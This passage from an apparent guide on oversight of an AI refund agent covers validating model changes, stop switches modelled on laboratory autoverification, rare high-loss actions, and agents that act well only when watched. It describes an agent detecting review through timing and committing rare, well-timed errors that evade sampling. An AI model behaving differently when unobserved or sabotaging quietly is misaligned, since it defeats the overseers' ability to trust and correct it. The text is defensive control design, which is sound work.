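Lowering a limit can only send more refunds to human review, so the old evidence still applies to those released without it. Raising the limit releases refunds that nobody has tested. A new model needs new evidence because it may make mistakes that the old one never made. The operator can shorten the wait for that evidence by running the new model, on a copy of the system, on old requests where the right refund is already known. This quickly shows whether the model gets ordinary refunds wrong, but not how it handles new kinds of request.

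An operator may also not know about a change, such as Anthropic's updates to Claude Code's classifier since March. The software should therefore compare the current versions with the validated ones before each release and hold the refund if they differ.

### Stopping and starting again

A stop switch is more useful if it can stop one kind of work at a time. *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process* (2017), from the hospital system FHS, tells laboratory workers how to disable autoverification for a single test method: they look up the method, type a reason and tick a box. On the accompanying *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Validation Form* (2003), staff record whether the fault was in the test method, the instrument, the middleware or the laboratory information system, and when they turned release off and on. They also record the conditions they tested, whether the system released each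 result and whether that was acceptable.

Stopping future releases does not correct results already released. ISO requires a laboratory that finds a fault to assess any results it may have released beforehand, correct them where necessary and tell the people who received them. The laboratory must also specify who may authorise work to resume. CITS's *Medical laboratory—Technical specification for artificial intelligence autoverification of urinalysis results* (2025), a Chinese standard for AI systems that release urine results, keeps the 2018 minimums and calls for separate procedures for emergency shutdown, recalling reports and restarting.

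For the refund agent, the switch has to be in software that the agent can't change. Turning it off should send waiting refunds to a person, and the operator should test this regularly. Somebody must also be available to review the refunds. At two minutes each, 100 refunds a day would take more than three hours. An operator that had reassigned all its reviewers would be under pressure to restart automatic release before anyone had found the cause of the problem. The National Health Commission requires laboratories to have enough staff to take over when automatic release is off.

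### Rare actions and observed agents

Counting past successes is a flawed way to grant permission, because agents build up long records on common, easy actions, while the worst damage may come from an action they take twice a year.

An agent's record should count only toward releasing the kind of action it covers. Thousands of correct refunds are no evidence that the agent can safely delete a customer database. Differences within one kind of action matter too. If 1% of 3,700 clean refunds were in a foreign currency, the operator has seen only 37 such refunds, and their error rate could be as high as 8%. The operator can count these refunds separately or keep sending them to a person.

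Some actions can never earn release this way. At an error rate just below 0.1%, a refund of up to €200 carries an expected loss of at most €0.20, while an action that could lose €1 million carries one of up to €1,000. Showing that this expected loss is no more than €5 would take about 600,000 clean cases. An action that happens twice a year will never accumulate that many, so a person should keep approving it. Seeded errors can still be used to measure how well the reviewer and the rules would handle such an action.

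An agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching is harder to deal with, because its clean record under review doesn't indicate how it will behave once review stops.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that models' tendency to undermine control is now a major challenge for safety testing. They call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Their companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including validated deployment, monitoring during operation, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. It also discusses the need for further study of when and how oversight shifts as organisations use agents, and of whether risk management works in real use. A counter is one way to decide when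 oversight should shift, but nobody appears to have published a trial of one for agents.

An operator can make observation harder for the agent to detect. The agent should receive the same prompt and the same messages whether a person or software will decide on the refund. Response times can reveal the difference, since a person takes minutes and software takes milliseconds, so the operator could pay all refunds in hourly batches. The operator should choose which released refunds to check only after the agent has acted. If errors are clearly more common in that sample than under full review, the agent may be behaving differently, although a change in the requests could also explain the increase.

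These precautions work best against an agent that misbehaves often. An agent that sent one in every 100,000 refunds to the wrong place, and chose when to do it, would almost certainly pass a count of 3,700 and a year of weekly samples. The rules themselves would then limit the damage. A maximum of €200 per refund, a list of accounts that have paid before and a cap on each day's total apply whatever the agent intends, provided that it can't change them. The operator should set the daily cap at an amount it could afford to lose if every refund that day were wrong.
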